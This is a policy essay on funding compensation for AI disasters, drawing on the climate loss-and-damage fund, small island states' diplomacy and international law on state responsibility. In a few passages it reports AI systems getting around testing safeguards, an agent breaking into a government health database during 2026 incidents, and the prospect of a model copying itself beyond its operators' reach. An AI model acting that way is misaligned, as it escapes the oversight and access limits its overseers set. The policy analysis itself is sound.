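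On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas sent floods through the valleys below. The floods killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and left thousands missing. Five days later, two Nepali ministers wrote to the loss-and-damage fund, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. Nepal then asked for $20 million, the most a country can request for one project. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares this with the government's estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and economic losses. Raju Pandit Chhetri, a Nepali climate negotiator, said the money was for rapid response and would be "a peanut" if spent on reconstruction.

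The board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, eight weeks after the flood, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million. The extra $1.6 million is probably for oversight, since the fund usually adds about 8% for that. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026), the sum is less than 0.5% of the $4.7 billion Nepal needs for recovery and reconstruction. Nepal must submit a full proposal before it receives any money, and the board has set no firm date for approving one.

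Board members disagreed about what the decision meant for later disasters. The EU's Jan Dusík said it was not a precedent, though the fund could learn from it. Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh answered, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning" (The New Indian Express, *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal*, 2026).

The argument continued at COP31, where governments had to agree on guidance for the board. An early draft asked the board to prioritize rapid payments and to consider triggers that would release money after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline, so the next disaster would not require another special meeting. The EU called the request micromanagement, and the negotiators in charge of the text removed it. The final text welcomes the decision on Nepal and encourages the board to learn from it, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations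 expose continuing divide over finance* (2026).

The wording on finance became weaker with each draft. The least developed countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for new, predictable grants. A later version only recognised the importance of "adequate and predictable resources", and the adopted text left out even that.

### Delay, voluntary money and fault

Governments took 31 years after the AOSIS proposal to agree on a fund. That would be far too slow for AI if the experts who expect great danger within several years are right. But governments have acted much faster on compensation before. The United States passed a law on compensation for nuclear accidents in 1957, and Western European states signed their first convention on the subject in 1960, both more than 25 years before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

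Nuclear companies wanted liability laws because they could not buy enough insurance and feared that one accident would bankrupt them. The laws guaranteed victims some money and capped what companies owed. AI developers might accept a similar deal if insurers refuse to cover them, and in late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. But the nuclear treaties bound only the countries that joined. The Soviet Union had joined none of them and paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

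Rich countries have insisted throughout that paying into the climate fund does not mean admitting fault. They would probably not have agreed to a fund otherwise. But a fund can make payment compulsory without assigning fault. Since 1978 an international fund has compensated victims of oil spills from tankers, whoever was to blame. In member countries, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute in proportion to its tonnage. In the climate negotiations, island states accepted the exclusion of liability without getting compulsory payments in return. Countries exposed to AI risk could insist on compulsory payments as a condition of accepting the same exclusion.

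Many people in the islands want the big emitters to acknowledge what they did, and a fund that leaves out fault and describes its payments as cooperation does not give them that acknowledgement. This drawback is smaller for AI at present, because no developer has yet caused a catastrophe.

### Harms an AI fund could cover

A compensation fund is useful after an AI catastrophe only if there are survivors to compensate and a working government through which to pay them, so it cannot help in the case of extinction. Several recent disasters, none of them caused by AI, suggest what smaller catastrophes might look like.

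In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. In 2022 a ransomware gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. The United States later gave the country $25 million to improve its cybersecurity, but Costa Rica had no right to that money, and another victim might have received nothing.

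Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on several continents. An AI system that ran power grids or payments in many countries could fail in the same way and cut off service to all its customers on the same day.

Epidemics could cost the most. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016 and cost the three worst-hit countries an estimated $2.8 billion. A fund could reasonably help with an outbreak of that size. But the IMF estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. A $50 billion fund would cover about 0.4% of such a loss, roughly the same share as Nepal may get of its reconstruction costs.

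Full compensation might be possible after a regional cyberattack but not after a pandemic. The fund should therefore concentrate on the first weeks of a disaster, when a little money can save many lives. It could pay for generators, emergency medical staff, cash for families who cannot reach their bank accounts, and early vaccine orders.

It is harder to decide whether an AI fund should cover lost jobs and everyday fraud. Both do real damage, and the Philippines might suffer more from the decline of its call centres than from a week without power. But nearly every country could claim for them every year, which would soon empty a disaster fund. Trade policy and development aid are better ways to address them.

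### What should trigger a payment

Caribbean governments have had a shared disaster insurer since 2007. It pays according to measurements such as wind speed and rainfall, so it can pay before anyone adds up the losses. It paid Jamaica about $90 million within weeks of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Nine months after the storm, the loss-and-damage fund's board was still postponing its first decision on a Jamaican request.

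Triggers can also be too strict. In 2017 the World Bank launched an insurance scheme for pandemics, financed partly by bonds whose buyers lost money if an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola epidemic then killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. The insurance paid nothing, because the disease also had to kill at least 20 people in a second country. For Covid-19 it paid about $196 million, but only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

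No measurement identifies AI's involvement in a disaster the way wind speed identifies a storm. A fund can measure deaths, lost output or days without electricity, but these do not show whether AI was involved. Proof could take years or never come. Scientists still disagree, for example, about where the Covid-19 virus came from.

Paying in two stages would reduce the problem. The fund would make a first payment within two weeks if the harm passed a fixed threshold and a technical panel found it plausible that AI had played a large part. It would pay the rest if an inquiry then found that AI had more likely than not played a large part. Otherwise, the country could repay the first payment slowly, as a low-interest loan. The thresholds in the table are examples.

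| Harm | Threshold for the first payment | Question for the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Losses above 0.5% of yearly output | Did AI do work that the attackers could not have done themselves? |
| Failed infrastructure | A tenth of the population without power, water or payments for two days | Did an AI system, or software it wrote, cause the failure? |
| Epidemic | An international health emergency, with signs that someone altered the pathogen | Did someone make it, and did AI help? |

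Suppose an attack shuts down the banks and ports of a country with a GDP of $20 billion and causes losses of $600 million. The threshold is $100 million, so the country qualifies. If the first payment is 10% of the estimated loss, the country gets $60 million within two weeks. If the fund covers half the loss in confirmed cases, the country gets another $240 million after the inquiry.

Criminals may soon use AI so routinely that it plays some part in almost every cyberattack, and nobody will be able to say what the attackers could have done without it. The fund would then have to cover all very large cyberattacks or none. Covering them all seems better, as long as the threshold is high enough to leave ordinary crime to insurers.

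Investigators would also need the developer's records of what its system did. States could require developers to keep these records and hand them over after a disaster, and let investigators assume that any records a company withheld would count against it. The fund could accept weaker evidence than a court would, because it would not be punishing anyone.

### Who would pay, and when

The 1963 formula can be adapted to AI by replacing reactor power with the computing power each country has for AI. The United States has about a third of the combined income of China and the rich countries, and China has about a fifth. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15% was in China. If income and computing power count equally, the United States would pay about 54% and China about 18%. If the fund collected $10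 billion a year, the American share would be $5.4 billion, less than 1% of what five American companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Governments could pay the half based on income, so Germany and Japan would contribute and Malawi would pay nothing. Companies could pay the half based on computing power. Computing power is a crude measure, but that matters less here because an error in a bill does less harm than an error in a safety rule. Another weakness is that the formula charges a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size. A large discount for good results in independent safety tests would do more to change companies' behaviour than the AOSIS formula would have done to reduce emissions.

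AOSIS could rely on interest for much of the fund's money because it expected decades to pass before the first claim. An AI contribution invested for five years at the same rate would grow by only 28%. Contributors would have to pay early, or at least make a promise to pay that nobody could withdraw.

Collecting the fund's money only after a disaster would be risky. The developer responsible might be bankrupt, and governments might need the money at home if the disaster were an epidemic that had reached them too. American nuclear law combines advance insurance with contributions after an accident. Reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or some $15 billion in total. The owners can bear this because the bill is divided among more than 90 reactors.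 There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI scheme would depend more on governments. It could keep a reserve of perhaps $20 billion for first payments and have a legal right to call for more.

Some of the money should go to exposed countries before anything goes wrong. Laboratories that can detect an unusual virus, paper copies of land registers and spare parts for power stations reduce the losses from an outbreak or attack. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, created in 2022, already makes grants for disease surveillance. AOSIS kept money for protection separate from money for losses, and an AI fund should do the same, because otherwise losses in a bad year could use up the money for prevention.

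A fund could also make developers less careful if they believed their contributions ended their responsibility for harm. The oil-spill fund can try to recover its payments from others responsible for a spill, and an AI fund could have the same right against a negligent developer. Countries that accept its money should remain free to sue for the rest of their losses. The AOSIS rule on preventable damage would be a fair check on countries making claims, since it reduces a claim only where the country could have afforded the precaution.

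The greatest obstacle is getting the United States to join. In September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A compensation fund would not control AI, but Congress would have to approve compulsory payments. Other countries could instead charge a levy on AI services sold in their own markets, but this could provoke US trade retaliation. Canada withdrew a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A fund without the United States could still pay for emergency aid after a cyberattack, but the country with the most frontier developers would contribute nothing.

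### The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity

The UN has been trying to raise money to help poorer countries use AI, not to compensate them for harm from it. In 2024 its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for this purpose, and governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest ways to finance such help with voluntary contributions. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund was still a proposal then and had no money to give out.

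The UN proposal would fund access to AI. It could train Malawian engineers or rent computing power for a university in Lilongwe, but it would not compensate a Malawian hospital after an attack destroyed its records. The two purposes overlap a little, since engineers who can build AI systems can often help repair damaged ones. Exposed countries still have reason to keep the funds separate, because developer countries could respond to requests for compensation by pointing to training programmes. Rich countries made a similar argument during the design of the FRLD, when they said existing institutions were already doing a lot about loss and damage.

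Combining the funds would also leave less money for disasters. Nearly every developing country could apply for training and computing power each year, but the first large claim for harm might not come for years. By then, a joint fund would probably have spent most of its money on training and computing power.

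## How small island states gained influence, and what exposed countries ask for on AI

A fund for AI harm, like the climate fund, would need money from governments that are free to refuse. Small island states have negotiated with such governments since 1990. Their economies are tiny, and large emitters could buy almost everything they sell from other countries. Yet they got the Paris Agreement to include a temperature goal that bigger countries had resisted for years. Exposed countries are trying to influence AI from a similar position, although some have far more economic power than any island state.

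### How the islands negotiated

In April 1987 high waves flooded much of Malé, the capital of the Maldives. Six months later President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom told the UN General Assembly that a rising sea could mean the death of his country. Small states met in Malé in 1989 to discuss sea-level rise and formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in Geneva the following year. It now has 39 members, 37 of which belong to the UN. They make up almost a fifth of the UN's member states but have less than 1% of the world's population.

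A climate conference holds dozens of meetings at once, too many for a delegation of four or five people to follow. Forming a bloc, AOSIS, lets small island states divide up the topics. A negotiator from Samoa might speak on finance for all 39 governments while one from Grenada handles adaptation.

The islands also gained from how climate conferences make decisions. The parties to the UNFCCC have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no country formally objects. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, some two dozen leaders agreed on a text among themselves, but Tuvalu and a few other countries rejected it in the final session, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

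But consensus protects oil exporters just as well, and a chair can interpret it loosely. In Dubai in 2023, the conference president declared the main decision adopted before the AOSIS negotiators had returned to the hall. Delegates gave the islands' complaint a standing ovation, but the decision did not change.

The islands relied on outsiders for expertise. Lawyers from FIELD, a London charity for environmental law, joined their delegations in the early 1990s, and the research institute Climate Analytics later advised them on science. This help let AOSIS bring finished drafts to the talks, including its 1991 proposal for an insurance pool. In 1994 it submitted the first draft of a protocol to the UNFCCC, which would have required rich countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. Governments accepted much weaker targets at Kyoto. The political scientist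 Carola Betzold has described AOSIS's approach as "borrowing" power.

Larger states were reluctant to oppose the islands in public because the islands had clearly done little to cause climate change. This also made the islands valuable allies. The EU wanted a stricter treaty than China or India did, and critics found it harder to accuse the Europeans of bullying poor countries when the Marshall Islands was on their side.

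### The 1.5°C goal

EU ministers had favoured a limit of 2°C since 1996. Before the Copenhagen conference, AOSIS asked for a limit well below 1.5°C, which most large emitters considered unrealistic. Governments kept 2°C but promised to review by 2015 whether 1.5°C would be better. That promise put the islands' number on the official agenda, though it looked like a small concession. The review brought in about 70 experts over two years, and its report concluded that governments should stop thinking of 2°C as a safe level of warming.

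The islands also needed votes, or at least no objections. During 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, met quietly with ministers from Europe and elsewhere. In the second week of the Paris conference they presented themselves as the High Ambition Coalition, which claimed the support of more than 100 countries. The United States joined and Brazil followed near the end, while China and India stayed out. Article 2 of the agreement set the aim of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. As part of the same package, the islands accepted the sentence excluding liability for loss and damage.

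The Paris conference then asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, which came out in October 2018. It projected that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C, and that the sea would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C. To stay near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The 2050 date became a standard that voters and investors could hold governments to. Countries with net-zero targets produced about a sixth of the world's economic output in mid-2019 and about nine-tenths by the end of 2021.

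Emissions have not fallen as the targets required, and warming is now passing 1.5°C. The Paris goal refers to an average over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C, such as 2024, does not breach it, but the remaining carbon budget equals only a few years of emissions. The UN Environment Programme expects about 2.8°C this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of the improvement is due to cheap solar panels and batteries, and it is hard to say how much the islands' goal contributed.

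The 1.5°C goal will still be useful after the world misses it. Governments can aim to bring temperatures back down to it by removing carbon dioxide from the air, and judges can measure national plans against it, as the International Court of Justice did in 2025 when it treated 1.5°C as the agreed main goal. But reefs that die before temperatures fall may not recover, and the sea will keep rising for centuries.

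### What the islands won and did not win

Small island states have had most success in winning formal statements and seats on official bodies. They have reserved seats on the bureau that runs the climate conferences and on the boards of the main climate funds. They also persuaded the UN General Assembly to take up sea level rise as a separate subject, with a first high-level meeting in 2024 and a declaration in 2026. Pacific governments had laid the groundwork by declaring in 2021 and 2023 that a country keeps its maritime zones and its statehood even if the sea covers its land. This could protect the fishing rights that provide much of the government's income in Tuvalu and Kiribati. Other countries give up little by recognising a neighbour's boundaries, which probably explains why so many have been willing to do it.

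Small island states had much less success when their demands would have cost other countries a lot. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about two-thirds higher than when AOSIS formed. The loss-and-damage fund has paid out nothing, and in November 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that "pledges are not payments" (Williams, 2026, *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*). The 1.5°C goal did change what governments had to promise, but AOSIS has spent 36 years on this, and countries worried about AI may not have that long.

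### AI at the UN in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI that week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The higher figure may include speeches outside the main debate.

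*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments outside the West and China. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the broadest case for inclusion, saying that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted those rules in a UN convention.

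Other leaders were more worried about missing out on AI. "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," said Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Bangladesh's prime minister made nearly the same point. Suminwa backed a UN fund for AI skills and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. At the Security Council, her foreign minister objected to developing countries becoming "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, Dunya News reported.

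Nigeria objected to the emphasis on danger. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that armies could use AI to wage war, but gave more weight to its use in health care, schools and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

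Pakistan tried to balance the two concerns. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

None of the eleven positions is a demand for compensation, and few deal with catastrophe. While the islands asked big emitters to cut emissions, most of these governments, including those of small islands, mainly ask the leading AI countries to share the technology. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, wanted small island states included in global AI projects from the outset, and warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use and maintain the technology. Bastian and Mottley were speaking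 for their own governments, not for AOSIS.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The most direct appeal about catastrophic risk came from Finland and Norway, which launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The call refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. The leaders want companies to submit their models to mandatory tests before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

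By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Germany, Canada and Australia. Singapore, a member of AOSIS, also signed at the start, but no Caribbean or Pacific island leader did, and neither did the United States or China.

The missing signatures matter more than they would have in 2015, when the High Ambition Coalition had the support of the world's second-largest emitter before the Paris text was final. Neither of the two countries whose companies the call mainly concerns has signed it. Its wording on a new institution is also cautious, since a government can "explore" an idea for years. Even so, the call is a better start than the islands had in 1990, when no large economy backed them.

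Rich exposed countries have taken the lead here. This has no real parallel in climate talks, where most rich countries were also large emitters. Norway can pay for its own lawyers and computer scientists. But it already has good access to AI, so it may give up less in a slowdown than Nigeria would. The call's drafters seem to have seen this problem, because they ask for stronger oversight without a wider gap in access to AI's benefits.

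### How development arguments could weaken safety rules

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), three researchers linked to the Kenyan research programme ILINA, foresaw some of this disagreement. They argue that developing countries could have a real effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe. Some of that influence is practical, because a country may host the data centres used to train a dangerous model, supply the workers who rate its answers, or be home to programmers who adapt a free model into something riskier. The rest comes from the "narratives" that developing countries adopt about what a problem is and who should solve it.

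Their climate example is India rather than the islands. Before the Paris conference, India and other developing countries argued that moving quickly away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that climate justice required leaving poorer countries room to develop. The Paris Agreement restates the principle of differentiated responsibilities. Under Article 4, developed countries "should" lead with cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets.

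In a second example, South Africa and its allies argued during the AIDS epidemic that public health mattered more than drug patents. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheap copies of patented drugs, and in 2003 they let countries without their own factories import them.

Abungu and colleagues worry that if developing countries came to believe highly capable AI was essential to their growth, they might support weaker international rules and relax their data and labour laws to attract AI companies. That could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous system. Abungu and colleagues recommend bringing these countries into negotiations early and explaining the risks to their officials.

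The two historical cases do not prove that narratives caused the outcomes. India was the world's third-largest emitter, so other countries needed its agreement whatever story it told. The US delegation had "shall" in the draft of Article 4 changed to "should" in the last hours because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval. On medicines, an anthrax scare in October 2001 had just led the United States to threaten to bypass a German company's patent, which made it awkward to deny South Africa the same right. The medicines case also had no safety risk comparable to AI's, because a cheap copy of a dangerous model might endanger people and a cheap copy of an AIDS drug does not.

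The paper has held up fairly well as a forecast, though. The claim that AI is crucial for development was widespread at the UN in 2026, and Nigeria's speech came close to the version the paper warned about. The paper did not foresee how many governments would want both access and safety. Kenya and South Africa, for example, signed the call for control and also asked for a larger African share of the technology.

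The strongest resistance to international rules in September came from the United States, a country that develops AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Developing countries could still weaken an AI safety treaty, but none exists yet.

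### Why exposed countries have not formed a bloc

In 1987 Gayoom could identify the countries that rising seas would submerge, but nobody can say in advance which countries AI would harm. An outbreak of an engineered pathogen could start anywhere, and a loss of control over AI could harm Americans as much as Malawians. Because nearly every country is a potential victim, exposure gives no particular group of countries a reason to organise. AOSIS members also have roughly similar interests, whereas the countries exposed to AI risk include the Netherlands, whose companies profit from frontier AI, and Malawi, which earns almost nothing from it.

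The wish for access to AI divides exposed countries further. In climate talks, Tuvalu could consistently argue for survival and India for growth. On AI, the same government often wants both protection from the risks and the benefits of the technology. Its cabinet may include a finance minister who hopes for cheap AI tutors and a security adviser who fears cyberattacks, and neither will want to offend the American companies that supply the service.

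A third reason is that AI has caused little visible damage. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AOSIS formed before most climate damage had occurred. But the islands had already experienced a flood and had a scientific forecast of what would come next.

The AI incidents of 2026 were smaller and struck richer places. One was the hack of Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Australia's prime minister disclosed another on the day of the Security Council meeting, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Poorer countries might not notice a similar breach, and would then struggle to build a campaign around it. According to Global Issues, Gill told reporters that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

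Exposed countries' incentive to organise could grow quickly after a serious incident. A cyberattack that shut down the banks of several Caribbean countries, for example, would give those countries a clear shared grievance. They would be better off if they had already agreed on their demands, as AOSIS did with its insurance plan.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

Exposed countries can meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* notes that a 2025 General Assembly resolution created it as a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation and share what works. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. The next session is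 in New York in May 2027.

The same resolution set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres told the July meeting that the panel would provide evidence and that the dialogue must provide direction. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Unlike at a climate conference, a majority in the Assembly can outvote the United States, but the Assembly's decisions do not bind anyone.

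The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had leverage in climate negotiations because it could withhold its agreement. Large emitters wanted a treaty with nearly universal support, and under consensus rules they needed the islands not to object. The United States and China do not need approval from countries such as Barbados to act on AI. They reached their own narrow arrangement on AI incidents in September 2026, and each has a veto at the Security Council. Exposed countries would gain the procedural power the islands had only if the countries developing AI came to want a universal agreement, perhaps to stop companies from moving to places with weak rules.

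Exposed countries could copy the islands' use of science, but start sooner. AOSIS got governments to ask scientists about 1.5°C, and the answers made that number hard to dismiss. IISD reports that at the July meeting Guterres listed "red lines" among his priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. A coalition could ask the panel to turn one red line into a test. For example, it could ask what result would show that a system can copy itself to other computers and stay out of reach of the people who run it. Such a test would be less precise than a temperature measurement, and developers would dispute it, but it would give exposed countries something more definite to defend than "safe AI". The islands needed nine years to get from Copenhagen to the IPCC's report, so the coalition would have to raise its question at the next session rather than the fifth.

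### What Barbados asked for in November

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mottley had already named the Bridgetown Initiative, her campaign to get vulnerable countries cheaper loans, after the city, so Barbados now has a leading part in both climate finance and AI. Guterres asked UN members to begin work on a common framework for managing AI risk, with shared approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Before the summit, Gill had said the plan was neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, but it would place no duty on OpenAI or the US government.

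The summit's call to action was mostly about capacity. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI skills and equipment in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. They also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. As in September, participants asked for both access and safety, and their proposals on access were more concrete.

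Mottley went further in a public conversation with Guterres, allAfrica reports. An interviewer raised the case of an AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank. Mottley agreed that the laboratory behind the agent should pay, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off a company's models in an emergency. The power to stop using what her country had bought "has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Payment for a hack is the closest of exposed countries' 2026 demands to the islands' old claim on the emitters.

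The condition of sale relies on countries' power as customers, which the islands lacked on climate, since refusing to buy American coal would hardly have slowed the rise of the sea. AI companies want customers everywhere, but a developer could leave Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, at almost no cost. It could not as easily leave the markets of Germany, Canada and Australia. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his AI security appeal before they can sell in a market.

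Some exposed countries also control things that developers need. The Netherlands has the only company that makes machines for printing the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest AI data centres. Both signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Using that power would hurt them, because they earn money from the industry and depend on the United States for security, but no member of AOSIS ever had comparable power to offer an ally.

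A kill switch would also protect Barbados only from services it had bought, such as a faulty AI system running the island's payments or hospital records. It would not stop an agent from attacking a Barbadian bank from a data centre in Texas, or criminals from using a free model they had already downloaded. To prevent such attacks, Barbados would need rules that apply where companies build and run the models, and the United States and China would still have to agree to them.

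## Proving causation and holding states legally responsible

Mottley's demand that a laboratory pay when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank is political, and the laboratory could ignore it. Small island states have spent years turning a similar demand about climate into a legal claim, and in 2024 and 2025 two international courts accepted much of their case. A state that wants compensation must still show that another state broke a duty and that the breach caused its loss. In climate cases, the hardest part has been proving that one emitter caused a particular loss. A break-in by an AI agent can be much easier to trace to its source, but most of the AI harms that exposed countries fear would not be.

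### The no-harm rule

Under what lawyers now call the no-harm rule, a state must prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule comes from a dispute over a privately owned lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s its sulphur fumes drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the end of 1931, and an arbitration tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal ruled, more narrowly than the modern rule, that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

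The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the principle a wider basis in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors had died. The court never established who laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

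Neither case makes a state the guarantor of everything that happens on its soil. The court judges a state by due diligence, meaning the care it took rather than the result. Suppose two countries each have a chemical plant that leaks into a river they share with a neighbour. One country had inspected its plant every year and forced the owner to replace old valves, while the other had no inspectors. The damage may be identical, but only the second country has broken the rule. (A few treaties do impose strict liability, which requires payment without fault.)

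### What the two courts held on climate

In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu set up a commission of small island states, mainly to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. Such an opinion interprets the law but, unlike a judgment, isn't binding. In May 2024 the tribunal found that greenhouse gases count as pollution of the sea because they warm it and make it more acidic. It concluded that states must therefore take all necessary measures to reduce them, and that complying with the Paris Agreement isn't automatically enough. China has joined the law-of-the-sea convention, but the United States never has.

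Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* traces the larger case to a campaign by law students at the University of the South Pacific that more than 130 states came to support. Vanuatu took up the students' idea, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The proceedings drew record participation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), and the court answered unanimously.

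The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) held that the no-harm rule also protects the climate. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another, as at Trail, and not a global process with millions of sources. The court held that states must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm. This requires suitable rules and their enforcement, attention to science and international standards, risk assessment, and notice to other states where appropriate. More capable states must do more. The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because the danger is "indisputably established".

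Most greenhouse gases come from companies and households, so a duty that covered only governments' own emissions would have achieved little. The court said that a state can break international law by failing to regulate companies' emissions, even though those emissions are not themselves the state's act. It mentioned licences to explore for fossil fuels and subsidies for producing them as possible breaches, but did not find that any particular state had committed one.

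*A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in them. A country that has not yet suffered damage can therefore demand that a polluter stop, but only injured states can claim compensation.

### Conditions for reparation

Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations. A claimant has to prove that the other state breached a duty, that the claimant suffered an injury, and that there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. If the claim succeeds, the responsible state must restore what it damaged where possible, for example by rebuilding infrastructure, and pay for what it cannot restore. The remedy can also include an apology.

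The court divided causation into two questions. A claimant must first show that climate change contributed to the flood or drought, which scientists can often do. The claimant must then show how far a particular state or group of states is responsible for the resulting damage. The court said this second link is harder but not impossible to prove, and left it to be decided case by case. It also held that a state cannot escape responsibility merely because many others contributed. Finally, it held that the climate treaties do not displace the ordinary rules of state responsibility, so the exclusion of liability agreed at Paris offers polluters limited protection.

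States still have almost nowhere to bring such a claim. The ICJ can decide a dispute between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Either could still consent to a particular case, or may already have consented to such cases in a particular treaty, but island states have no general way to sue the two largest emitters.

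The ICJ's opinion has had more influence in national politics and courts. In January 2026 a court in The Hague held that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change, and ordered it to set binding emission targets. Vanuatu drafted a General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice. In February the Trump administration urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, which suggests that the administration thought the opinion could do harm.

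### From one company's emissions to a loss

Scientists have been working on the link that the ICJ left open. They usually start with the weather. To judge how much warming contributed to a heatwave, they run climate models with and without human emissions and compare how often such a heatwave occurs. If *P*₀ is its yearly probability without the emissions and *P*₁ its probability with them, the share of the present risk that comes from warming is

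1 − *P*₀/*P*₁.

If a heatwave that once had a 1% chance each year now has a 5% chance, warming accounts for 80% of the risk. A share above 50% means warming has more than doubled the risk, and some courts treat a doubling as proof that a factor more likely than not caused the harm.

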